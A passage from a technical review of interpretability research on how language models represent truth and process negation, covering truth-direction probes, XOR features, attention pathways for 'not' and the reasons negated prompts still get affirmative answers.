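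Marks and Tegmark compared activations at the full stop that ends each sentence. In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction separating true from false negated sentences was opposite to the direction for affirmative sentences. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in the middle layers and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model represents two features. One correlates with truth in both datasets, and the other, perhaps "close association", correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Training a probe on both datasets improved its accuracy on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary.

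To test whether the model uses these directions, they subtracted the average activation of false statements from the average of true ones. They then added this vector to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true statements, and had the model label each statement TRUE or FALSE. The effects are scaled like patching effects, so 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or true statements FALSE as confidently as it labels false ones.

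| Data that supplied the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative city statements | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Affirmative and negated city statements | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Non-factual text with a likely or unlikely last word | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These effects are large, and adding negated sentences to the data increased them. However, Marks and Tegmark measured them only on affirmative statements, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". An affirmative statement is true exactly when the claim inside it is true, so the experiment cannot show whether the model relied on the truth of the sentence or of the claim. The last row also complicates the interpretation, because a direction taken from text that states no facts was nearly as effective at making the 13B model treat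 false statements as true. This is possibly because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish sentences.

### The two-direction model

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea of two features into an equation. They gathered statements on six topics, negated each one with "not", and recorded the activation at the full stop in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. They approximated each activation a as

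a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the average activation of the dataset, with affirmative and negated statements on a topic counted as separate datasets. The other two vectors, which they fitted by least squares, are the general truth direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive truth direction t_P. For four sentences about Paris the equation gives:

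| Sentence | τ | p | τp | a − μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Spain. | −1 | +1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | −t_G + t_P |
| Paris is not in Spain. | +1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |

The τp column is +1 for both sentences about France and −1 for both about Spain, so t_P follows the truth of the core claim, which is the sentence without "not". Despite its name, t_P does not mark negation. Any marker for negation in this equation is part of μ. If the equation is right, the model represents two truth values at the full stop at layer 12, one for the core claim and one for the whole sentence.

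This explains the earlier failures. True and false affirmative sentences differ along t_G + t_P, so a probe trained on them learns that direction. Suppose t_G and t_P are at right angles, with squared lengths G and P. The probe's score is then G + P for "Paris is in France", but P − G for "Paris is not in France" and G − P for "Paris is not in Spain". It therefore gets every negated sentence wrong if P is larger and right if G is larger, and it can't separate true from false ones if the two are equal. True and false negated sentences differ along t_G − t_P, whose dot product with t_G + t_P is also G − P. As G overtakes P, the affirmative and negated directions go from opposed to perpendicular to aligned, as Marks and Tegmark observed across layers.

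When Bürger and colleagues held out one topic at a time, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, whereas t_P did well on affirmative statements but scored near zero on negated ones. They found the same structure in Gemma-7B and LLaMA2-13B. Their full classifier reached 94 per cent on unseen topics, no better than logistic regression trained on both polarities. On sentences joined by "and" or "or", which neither method had seen in training, the full classifier scored 75 per cent and logistic regression scored 70.

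### Truth as an exclusive-or

For a sentence of this kind, T is 1 if its core is true, and N is 1 if it negates that core. The sentence is true when exactly one of the two is 1, so its truth is their exclusive-or (XOR). A linear probe cannot compute this if the network represents T and N only as separate directions, because N would have to lower the probe's score when T is 1 and raise it when T is 0. For the same reason, "not" cannot work by adding a fixed amount to an answer's score. Such a probe can get at most three of the four combinations of T and N right, or 75 per cent if they are equally common. A linear probe that does much better on mixed affirmative and negated sentences must be using a feature that a nonlinear part of the network has already computed from T and N together.

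Samuel Marks's forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* gives a reason not to assume that the model computes this in order to handle negation. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, had suggested that models often make the XOR of two features readable even when they have no evident use for it, and Marks set out to refute this. He put "Alice:" in front of half of the city sentences and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then trained linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B to detect the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains 'not'". The probes were almost perfectly accurate, even though nothing in ordinary text seems to depend on that combination.

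Several replies proposed that such combinations are by-products of nonlinear layers. Let a and b be features with value 0 or 1, and let relu(x) equal x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Then

a + b − 2·relu(a + b − 1)

is 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 in the other cases. A single neuron that fires only when both are present, for whatever purpose, is enough to let a linear probe read the XOR. One commenter passed artificial features through ten randomly initialised MLPs and found that their XORs became readable if the input contained many copies of each feature, but not if it contained one. Another thought that attention heads carrying both features might store each one slightly differently when the other is present.

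Pure chance doesn't seem to explain the result in a real model. When Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but did no better than 75 per cent on their XOR. Marks leaned towards the view that many useful features each correlate slightly with the combination, so a probe can add them up. Shah pointed out that "not" may be a special case, because a model needs an XOR with "contains 'not'" to work out the effect of a negation. A model might compute such combinations routinely and use only some of them.

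The size of a feature might help distinguish a by-product from a variable the model needs. In Marks's data, "contains 'not'" appeared in the first principal component, the direction of greatest variation, while its XOR with "Alice" became visible only from about the sixth component onwards. In *Truth is Universal*, the first two components corresponded closely to t_G and t_P, but Bürger and colleagues had first averaged away the variation unrelated to truth, so the two analyses can't be compared directly.

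Geometry also doesn't show the order in which the model computed these values. Polarity, the truth of the core and the truth of the sentence are each the XOR of the other two, so a snapshot in which all three are readable doesn't show which one the model derived from the others.

### Truth directions in newer models

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every false statement scores above every true one. A probe trained on affirmative city statements was almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10 and became high in the middle layers.

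Over the same layers, t_G overtook t_P. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33 per cent, and after that t_G's share was larger while t_P's declined. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage. They also say that early probes capture polarity. That doesn't quite fit their design, because every training sentence was affirmative, so polarity could not have distinguished true sentences from false ones. A probe that detected core truth or matching names would produce the reversal they found. On that reading, the core's truth value becomes readable at the full stop first, and the sentence's truth value replaces it a few layers later.

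More capable models may get further through this transition. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of the same statements, using one layer per model:

| Model | Topics out of six with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
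| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues take this as evidence that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. The threshold is low, though. In the two-direction model, crossing it requires only that t_G outweigh t_P at the chosen layer. A failure at one layer could mean that the smaller model has no general direction, or has one weaker than t_P there. Their control with random weights is firmer evidence. On statements about animals, probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a randomly initialised Llama-3.1-8B and 1.0 on the trained one.

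Probes trained on single statements also transfer to compound ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bao and colleagues found above-chance results for both "and" and "or" on all six topics, though the results for "or" were clearly weaker on three. Poulis and colleagues found good transfer to "and" at layer 25. So the main findings of 2023 and 2024 hold in these models, provided the probe uses a late enough layer or its training data include negated sentences. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest has 70 billion parameters.

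The direction is less stable when the surrounding text changes. Poulis and colleagues report that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the learned direction almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight published probes they tried failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. A direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements may therefore still depend on the point of view the model is writing from.

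### Why a truth direction does not locate the operation

In the two-direction model, adding "not" to "Paris is in France" changes t_G + t_P into −t_G + t_P. Adding it to "Paris is in Spain" changes −t_G − t_P into t_G − t_P. In both cases, the t_G term reverses sign and the t_P term is unchanged. Negation also changes μ in the same way for both sentences, which resembles the shared shift that Yoon and colleagues measured on questions. A fixed shift could not produce the reversal of t_G, which is the kind of reflection that the definition of negation requires.

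But this compares finished vectors from separate runs, and no component of the network has to perform the reflection. The model might combine "not" with the rest of the claim at the word "France" or only at the full stop, and a probe at the full stop could give the same readings either way. The layer at which t_G overtakes t_P shows when the result becomes prominent at that position, but gives little evidence about which components produced it.

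The interventions have a similar limit, because they act on the truth value that results. Marks and Tegmark pushed the representations of statements directly towards "true" or "false", which bypasses whatever the model does with "not". *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) also moves the activation of a premise along such a direction, then checks whether a following hypothesis moves too. It did, which suggests that a truth value, once computed, affects later text, and that these directions are one of the causal routes by which a model takes earlier sentences into account.

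To test the operation, a researcher would need an interchange intervention that copies N from one sentence into another without changing T. The researcher would first have to find where the model represents "not" before the model combines it with the rest of the sentence.

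## How models combine "not" with the phrase it negates

A model can complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "dog" in two ways. It can raise the scores of animals in general and then lower those of frogs, toads and newts, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it can use what they call construction, forming a representation of "not an amphibian" as a whole that combines with "animal" to raise the scores of dogs and cows.

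The model's answer is a poor guide to which of these happened. In the table below, with invented scores, "animal" on its own gives every animal a score of 10, and negation then makes a difference of 4 points:

| Word | "Animal" alone | With suppression | With construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| frog | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| toad | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| dog | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| cow | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| table | 5 | 5 | 5 |

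"Dog" scores 4 points higher than "frog" under both suppression and construction. Probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the two mechanisms would produce identical probabilities if every word in the vocabulary were an animal. Here, the results differ only in how the animals score relative to "table". To tell suppression from construction, researchers have to examine what individual components add to the residual stream.

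Earlier evidence for suppression was mixed. Zhou and colleagues cite several studies that found attention heads that lower the score of whatever word they attend to, as suppression requires. They also cite a 2021 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues, which suggested that models work more by promoting words than by suppressing them.

### From "not" to "amphibian"

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 factual questions by hand, expanded the set to 162 with GPT-4, and put each question into four templates, such as "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:". The resulting 648 pairs of prompts cover subjects from planets to operating systems. In each pair, the affirmative prompt replaces "not" with "indeed". The team traced the mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two open models without instruction tuning.

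They first looked at the last token of the negated phrase, here "amphibian", to find the layers where its activations could be used to tell whether "not" or "indeed" came before. They projected the activations onto the two directions of greatest variance, fitted a linear classifier, and tested it on held-out prompts. Accuracy was close to perfect by layer 4.

One direction worked across all these subjects, and the difference was large enough to appear in the top two directions. These results are more informative than the high accuracy, which is unsurprising for prompts that differ by a word. Attention must have brought information about "not" to "amphibian" by layer 4. But Zhou and colleagues think the vector there may be the sum of a part for "not" and a part for "amphibian". In that case, the two are in the same place but the model hasn't yet combined them.

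### The attention layers that carry the negation

Information about the negated phrase also has to reach the end of the prompt, and Zhou and colleagues used two interventions to find the layers that carry it there. In the first, a form of path patching, they ran the negated prompt but replaced the final token's attention output in a few neighbouring layers with the output from the "indeed" prompt. They kept the attention weights in the other layers at their original values and let the MLPs recompute. If the model switched from "dog" to "frog", the replaced layers had been supplying the negation.

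The second intervention needs no paired prompt. It lets the final token attend only to itself and to the marker that opens the text, so attention brings in nothing from the rest of the sentence. Zhou and colleagues use the term "attention sink" because heads tend to put their weight on the opening marker when they have nothing relevant to attend to. In Llama, these two positions already received 79.5 per cent of the final token's attention on average, so the restriction is less drastic than it may seem.

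Both interventions pointed to the middle layers of the network. In Llama, disabling attention around layer 14 of 32 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, and Mistral gave a similar curve. Disabling it around layer 17 improved accuracy, because some heads there push the model towards the affirmative answer. Disabling it in much later layers made little difference. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) tested the 12-layer GPT-2 Small on 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences. They also found the strongest effects in the middle, concentrated in a few heads in layers 4 to 6.

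The path-patching result is more specific than the attention-sink result because the "indeed" prompt contains the same animals and category, and only the negation differs. The attention sink also cuts off information about "animal" and "amphibian". Neither intervention shows which earlier word the information came from, because both change everything that reaches the final token in those layers. It is reasonable to infer from the decoding result that the information comes from "amphibian".

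### Testing the evidence for construction

Zhou and colleagues examined what these layers contribute by applying the logit lens to the attention output at the final token, which shows the words that output promotes. When the prompt contained "not" and "gas", they found "solid". They found "America" for "not in Asia" and "inland" for places not located near the ocean. They took these words as signs of a representation of "not Y", where Y is the negated phrase.

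If this is right, the model must combine "not" with the negated phrase before the final token receives the information. If the vector at "gas" were only the sum of a vector for "not" and a vector for "gas", a head with constant attention weights would pass on two separate contributions. "Not" would then contribute the same thing whatever phrase it negated, so it could not promote "solid" in one prompt and "inland" in another. The most likely place for the required nonlinear step is the MLPs at the negated phrase, somewhere between layers 4 and 14, though heads whose attention depends on both words could also contribute. Zhou and colleagues did not test those MLPs by intervention, so nobody has yet observed the combination in these prompts.

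Their main figure for construction is that in more than 80 per cent of examples, at least one strongly promoted word in at least one layer was related to "not Y". They took the ten most strongly promoted words from each of layers 10 to 18 and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, decide which were related.

This is an easy condition to meet. Each example had 90 chances to pass. If a layer had a one-in-six chance of containing an accidental match, and the layers were independent, the share of examples with at least one match would be

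1 − (5/6)⁹ ≈ 0.81

which is about the figure they report. The real rate of accidental matches is unknown, and adjacent layers are unlikely to be independent. But even a low rate per layer could account for much of the result.

The annotator's instructions excluded noise, general topic words and anything speculative. But they allowed any category incompatible with Y, which for "in Asia" covers every place name outside Asia. The worked example was also generous. For "not biodegradable", it counted "commercial" because it could relate to "unnatural", and "Remaining" because it could relate to something that doesn't decompose.

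The figure has no control. The same annotator could have looked for "not gas" words in the output of the "indeed a gas" prompts, or judged each list of words against the phrase from a different question. If "solid" appeared just as often after "indeed", the topic would explain it, rather than the negation. The appendix describes neither test. Its randomisation test, which uses 500 random choices of answer words, only checks whether the model's final scores respond to negation at all.

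Some indirect evidence suggests that the matches are more than noise. They were most frequent at layer 14, where the interventions had their largest effect, and an annotator that accepted random words would not produce this peak. However, layer 14 might write more meaningful words of every kind, including words for the general topic, which would also produce a peak.

To test for suppression, Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure with the ten lowest-scoring words. After "not" and "Europe", these included "Europeans" and "europe". The team found words related to Y in more than 30 per cent of examples, again most often at layer 14, and concluded that models use both suppression and construction but rely more on construction.

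The comparison between 80 and 30 per cent only weakly supports that ranking. Far more words are compatible with "not in Europe" than are closely tied to "Europe", so a list of ten words is more likely to include a match for "not in Europe". The counts also don't measure how strongly each component affects the output. A component that greatly lowers the score of "frog" counts the same as one that slightly raises the score of "dog". The two effects don't have to come from different places, though *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), a study of instructions not to mention something, found that early layers suppressed the forbidden word while a few middle-layer heads amplified it.

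### From the negated phrase to an answer

"Solid" isn't yet an answer to a question about a material that is not a gas. Zhou and colleagues looked for the components that turn it into one, such as "silver". For each prompt they took the direction that separates the correct answer to the negated prompt from the correct answer to the affirmative one,

d = u(correct when negated) − u(correct when affirmative)

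where u(w) is the unembedding vector for word w. They then measured how much more each component contributed along d in the negated run than in the affirmative run, and did the same with the attention-sink run in place of the affirmative one. MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 scored highly in both comparisons.

Zhou and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the output of these MLPs into features. For the gas prompt, one feature in layer 22 promoted "metal", "silver" and "metallic". For the prompt about operating systems that are not open source, a feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". The words these features promoted were easy to interpret, but most of the words they demoted were not. The researchers see this as further support for construction.

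These examples make the account concrete, but there are few of them. Zhou and colleagues checked around 50 features for each of about 20 prompts and found 13 interpretable promoting features across eight of the prompts. In the other cases, the features made no sense or the autoencoder's reconstruction error accounted for the effect. They also didn't test whether removing the 13 features changed the answer. A feature for Microsoft Windows is presumably useful in many prompts without negation, so it is better evidence about the result of the computation than about how the model handles "not".

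### How "not" travels in questions about facts

Yoon and colleagues paired negated questions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", with their affirmative versions, which have a particular answer. The 105,048 pairs come from six existing datasets of questions about real facts, invented worlds and images. To study the mechanism, they kept only pairs in which the model had given a suitable new answer to the negated question. This left 1,540 held-out pairs for Gemma 3-12B.

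They sorted the other words in each prompt by role. "Spain" is an answer word, because the answer depends on it, and "the capital of" consists of category words, which determine that the answer should be a city. The output of attention at one token is a sum over the earlier tokens it attends to, so it is possible to isolate the part that comes from one group of words, G:

c(G → t) = Σ_h W_h Σ_(s in G) α_h(t, s) v_h(s)

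Here α_h(t, s) is head h's attention weight from token t to token s, v_h(s) is the information the head takes from s, and W_h maps the result into the residual stream. Yoon and colleagues replaced this part alone with its value from the paired prompt, in four layers at a time. They measured how far the model's preference moved towards its preference on the paired prompt, as a percentage of the gap between the two.

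| Path | Layers with the largest effect | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "not" → category words | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| "not" → final token, directly | – | 1.3% at most |
| category words → final token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| other words → final token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| answer words → final token | 28–31 | 15.6% |

The largest effects therefore follow a route from "not" to "the capital of" and then to the end of the prompt. As Yoon and colleagues point out, each row comes from a separate intervention, so the table doesn't establish a single sequence of steps. The route through the category words can't exist in one of their datasets, where prompts have the form "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", because the category words come before "not" and can't receive information from it. The equally large effect from other words suggests the model has additional routes.

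Yoon and colleagues separately changed the attention weights and the information at "Spain", and found that the weights accounted for most of the effect. The vector at "Spain" can apparently still supply what the model needs to produce "Madrid", but the final token attends to it less.

*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a very similar sequence in Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Negation first becomes part of the information about the relation, such as "capital of", and this information reaches the final position in middle-to-late layers. Later layers then move the model away from the original answer, partly by reducing attention to the subject, here "Spain". The paper concludes that the model does not finish computing the original answer and then negate it in a separate late step. The agreement with Yoon and colleagues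 is encouraging, but both studies used Gemma 3, so it is partly a repeated finding about one model family.

This sequence makes sense given how models recall facts without negation. According to research reviewed in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), information about the subject builds up at the subject's last token, while attention carries information about the relation to later positions, where the model retrieves the answer. "Not the capital of" is a modified relation, so a model that already sends the relation to the end of the prompt can send the negation with it, without a separate mechanism for moving "not".

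### A shared change at the final token

In Gemma 3-12B, negating a question shifts the final token's activation in a similar direction across examples. Yoon and colleagues call the mean shift the negation signal. Subtracting it often restored the model's answer to the question without negation, and it also moved the outputs of later attention and MLP layers towards their values on that question.

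Yoon and colleagues compared each negated prompt with a shorter one, so part of the similarity could arise because any extra word shifts the activations in a common direction. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by using "indeed". Subtracting the shift often restores the original answer, so at least part of the shift carries information about negation. Testing a neutral word in the same place, as in "What is officially the capital of Spain?", would show how large that part is.

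The same test gave weaker results in models from other families:

| Model | Layer | Original answer, no subtraction | Original answer, after subtraction | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 18 | 13.8% | 40.1% | 22.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 24 | 4.6% | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 1.1% | 11.6% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 24 | 19.6% | 19.7% | −1.2% |

The Llama row understates the effect because layer 24 is too late for that model. Subtraction at layer 13 worked better than at any other layer. In a further experiment on the two factual datasets, subtracting at layer 14 and continuing while the model wrote its answer shifted Llama's preference by 21 per cent. Zhou and colleagues found the attention that matters for "not an amphibian" in this same part of the model, using different prompts, a different method and the version without instruction tuning. The evidence for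 such a signal in Qwen remains weak.

### Heads and neurons that change the answer

Yoon and colleagues then looked for the later components that respond to the signal in Gemma 3-12B, and described three types. Some heads reduce their attention to answer words. When the model successfully changed its answer, head 13 in layer 31 gave these words 36.3 per cent of its attention in the plain question and 8.6 per cent in the negated one. Other heads attend more to category words and promote the category in general. One head in layer 26, for example, promoted "color", "colour" and "pigment". Some MLP neurons promote particular members of the category, such as Paris among cities.

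To measure the influence of selected components, they replaced those components' values in the negated run with their values from the plain question. The changes below are in natural-log units, so +1 multiplies an answer's probability by about 2.7.

| Change made in the negated run | Original answer | New answer | Shift towards the original preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore what head 13 in layer 31 takes from answer words | +0.13 | −0.03 | 0.8% |
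| Restore five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4% |
| Restore 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7% |
| Restore the heads and the neurons | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2% |
| Double the effect of negation on the 256 neurons | −8.26 | −1.06 | −28.2% |

Random sets of five heads shifted the preference by 2.1 per cent, and random sets of neurons by 0.1 per cent, so the selected components clearly matter more than random ones. But no single component is decisive. The head whose attention dropped sharply accounts for less than 1 per cent through its attention to answer words, and all the selected components together restore only about a third of the original preference.

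Another experiment showed that much of the signal's influence on the answer passes through the selected heads and neurons. On 612 pairs from the two factual datasets, removing the signal brought back the original answer in 56.6 per cent of cases. When Yoon and colleagues also set the selected components to the values they normally have under negation, this fell to 17.4 per cent. Doing the same with random components left it at about 57 per cent. The other three models showed the same pattern, with smaller differences of 7 to 12 percentage points.

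The division into three types is less secure. Yoon and colleagues describe the second type as supporting the whole category, but removing one of their examples, head 8 in layer 25, raised the original answer by 1.47 units and lowered the new one by 0.49. This head seems more like one that suppresses "Madrid". In a sample of 36 prompts, the logit lens also showed it supporting the category slightly less with negation than without.

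The neurons' role is ambiguous too. Yoon and colleagues say that the neurons promote alternatives, yet doubling their response made both answers less likely and reduced the probability of the original several thousandfold. The researchers interpret this as mainly suppression of the original. But a word's probability also falls when other words gain, as in the invented frogs and dogs example, so these results don't show whether the neurons suppress "Madrid" or promote its rivals. Which neurons matter most also depends on the subject. When Yoon and colleagues picked the 256 most important neurons for each kind of question separately, on average only 21.5 per cent were among the 256 most important overall.

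### Answer categories and default answers

A model that answers "Paris" has kept one part of the original answer, that it is a city, and changed another, which city it is. Yoon and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for these parts separately. They trained DAS on questions without negation, using four-dimensional spaces.

To find what they call candidate preference, they paired questions from the same category, such as those about the capitals of Spain and France. They then searched for a space in which copying the activation from the question about France into the one about Spain changes "Madrid" to "Paris". To find the answer category, they paired questions from different categories, such as one about a city and one about a sport. Copying the activation in this space from the sport question into the city question had to make sports more likely as a group, without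 favouring the sport that answers the sport question.

Both searches succeeded on questions held out from training. In Gemma 3-12B, copying the candidate space moved the preference between two answers by 32 to 38 per cent, depending on the category, while random spaces of the same size had almost no effect. Copying the category space at layer 27 moved the preference between categories by 74 per cent (with a wide 95 per cent interval, from 33 to 104), and random spaces again had almost no effect. Copying the category space between two questions of the same kind moved the preference between their answers by only 4.6 per cent, so the space carries little information about the particular answer.

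Yoon and colleagues then compared the activations for negated and plain questions within these spaces. The category part stayed largely the same, while the candidate part changed. This matches the behaviour of the eight models they tested, whose new answers belonged to the right category in 87 to 98 per cent of cases. They learned the spaces without negation, so the learning process could not have created the difference between negated and plain questions. They caution that finding the category information in the activations of a negated question doesn't prove that the model uses it there.

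The change in the candidate part had a similar direction for all questions in a category, and pointed towards the answer that the model gives most often under negation. If the model were working out "a city other than Madrid", the direction should depend on the city to avoid. The neurons also favoured the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. The model seems to move towards a default answer while weakening its support for the original one. It can repeat the original answer when that is also the default, or when the correction is too weak.

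### Excluding a class and excluding one answer

Zhou and colleagues found a representation of the negated phrase, while Yoon and colleagues found a default answer. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two sets of prompts require different things. "Not the capital of Spain" excludes a single city. A model that always answered "Paris" would be wrong only about France, so a representation of "not Madrid" would help it little. "Not an amphibian" excludes a whole class. "Dog" would be a good default answer when the excluded class is amphibians, birds or fish, but it fails for "not a mammal" and "not a pet". English also has words for what some negated phrases describe, such as "inland" for "not near the ocean", but it has no word for cities other than Madrid.

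In ordinary conversation, negation may work more like this than like a logical complement. The complement of "the capital of Spain" is everything else, including bananas. *Linguistic issues behind visual question answering* cites an argument by Germán Kruszewski and colleagues that conversational negation instead brings up a set of alternatives. In "an animal that is not an amphibian", the word "animal" names the alternatives. In the question about Spain, the model has to infer from "the capital of" that it should name another city.

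The two papers also use "suppression" to mean different things. Yoon and colleagues describe heads that stop supporting the original answer. A head that gave "Madrid" 3 points in the plain question might give it 1 in the negated question, so "Madrid" loses 2 points although nothing pushes it down. Zhou and colleagues looked for the words that the attention output scores lowest in the negated run. A low score there is closer to an active push against Y. A model could do either without the other, and measuring the change between two runs wouldn't distinguish them.

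Both findings fit an outline in which information about "not" moves to the words it applies to in early layers, reaches the end of the prompt around the middle of the network, and influences the answer through later MLPs. The main open question is whether the information that reaches the end of the prompt depends on the excluded phrase. A direct test would keep "animal" constant and compare "not an amphibian" with "not a mammal". If the model constructs a negated representation, the attention output around layer 14 should promote different words in the two prompts. If the model uses a default, that output should promote "dog" in both. Neither paper reports this comparison, although Zhou and colleagues' prompts would suit it well.

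### Comparisons with human negation

Both papers compare their results with research on people, and they reach nearly opposite conclusions. Zhou and colleagues say that the neuroscience literature fits construction, because researchers in that field argue that people explicitly form a negated representation. They cite, among other studies, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*. According to the summary by Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024) in *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, people first interpret a negated adjective as if it were affirmative, then shift towards the opposite without quite reaching it. This supports the idea that people build a new meaning, and fits less well with the idea that they immediately replace "not gas" with "solid". However, the study tested adjectives, whereas many of the negated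 phrases in the model study name classes.

According to Yoon and colleagues, people first retrieve the original meaning and use it to work out what to exclude, whereas models suppress the original answer and promote one they favour. Some experiments support this account of people. *Grasping the Alternative* describes an eye-tracking study in which adults heard a negated description with two possible objects in view. They looked first at the object the description ruled out, then at the right one.

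Psychologists disagree about how general this is. *Verifying Negative Sentences* distinguishes two research traditions. Researchers in the first hold that people represent the positive statement as a step towards understanding its negation. Those in the second find that negative sentences in a suitable context are no harder than positive ones and often don't seem to require that step. Yoon and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg in support of the two-step account, but *Verifying Negative Sentences* places it in the second tradition. In their appendix, Yoon and colleagues acknowledge later work suggesting that the steps needn't be strictly sequential. *"Looking at" Negation* proposes that people take in the negation quickly but are slower to replace "not blue" with an alternative such as "yellow".

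The contrast with people may also depend on the model's task. For statements such as "Paris is not in France", probes on early layers appear to detect whether "Paris is in France" is true, and probes a few layers later appear to detect whether the whole sentence is true. That order is closer to the two-step account of human negation than anything Yoon and colleagues found in questions that ask for a different answer.

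## Why models that register a negation can still ignore it

A negation can move a model's scores in the right direction without changing its answer. Zhou and colleagues observed errors such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird" in models whose scores nearly always respond to negation. They attribute such errors to late attention layers that favour the affirmative answer. Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak, and built a training method based on that explanation.

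### Accuracy and sensitivity

Zhou and colleagues measured a model's response to negation separately from its final choice. Each of their pairs of prompts comes with two answers, one right for the affirmative prompt P₊ and one right for the negated prompt P₋. Let Δ(P) be the score of the second answer minus the score of the first when the model reads prompt P. Then:

- accuracy on affirmative prompts = share of pairs with Δ(P₊) < 0
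- accuracy on negated prompts = share of pairs with Δ(P₋) > 0
- sensitivity = share of pairs with Δ(P₋) > Δ(P₊)

A pair can pass the last test and fail the second, as in this example with invented scores:

| Prompt | "bird" | "dog" | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that can indeed fly is a | 15 | 9 | −6 |
| An animal that cannot fly is a | 13 | 12 | −1 |

Negation raises Δ by 5 points. "Dog" goes from about one four-hundredth as likely as "bird" to more than a third as likely, so the pair counts towards sensitivity. But "bird" is still more likely, so the negated prompt counts as an error.

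Six open models without instruction tuning were 92 to 97 per cent accurate on affirmative prompts but only 45 to 58 per cent accurate on negated ones. Sensitivity was at least 95 per cent in all six. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of several right and several wrong answers for each prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 53 and 64 per cent, still far below accuracy on affirmative prompts.

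High sensitivity is limited evidence that a model applies negation, because a model could also score high if "not" only made it less confident. If "not" halved every Δ, Llama-3.1, which is right on 95.2 per cent of affirmative prompts, would have a sensitivity of 95.2 per cent, close to its actual 97.4, but would get only 4.8 per cent of negated prompts right. It actually gets 50.5 per cent of them right, so it must correctly reverse its preference in at least 45.7 per cent of pairs, which a loss of confidence can't explain. In the other pairs, a change in the right direction could be a weak version of the same process or something less specific, such as a loss of confidence.

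Guessing between two answers would also give 50 per cent accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suspected a bias towards the affirmative answer instead, and looked for it in checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo 2, an open model. The model was sensitive to negation from an early stage, but its accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early in training before recovering and levelling off. Guessing would have kept accuracy near 50 per cent, so for a period OLMo 2 systematically preferred the answer that the negation excluded. Perhaps it learned to associate frogs with amphibians before it learned to override that association after "not". Zhou and colleagues trace the finished model's shortcut attention to this period, but the accuracy curve doesn't show which components produced the bias.

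### Late attention that favours the affirmative answer

To find the source of the errors in finished models, Zhou and colleagues used a cumulative version of their attention-sink ablation. From a chosen layer onwards, attention can bring in nothing more from the rest of the prompt, but the MLPs still run. The researchers tried every starting layer and reported the best result for each model:

| Model | Accuracy on negated prompts | With late attention disabled | Disabled from layer |
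|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

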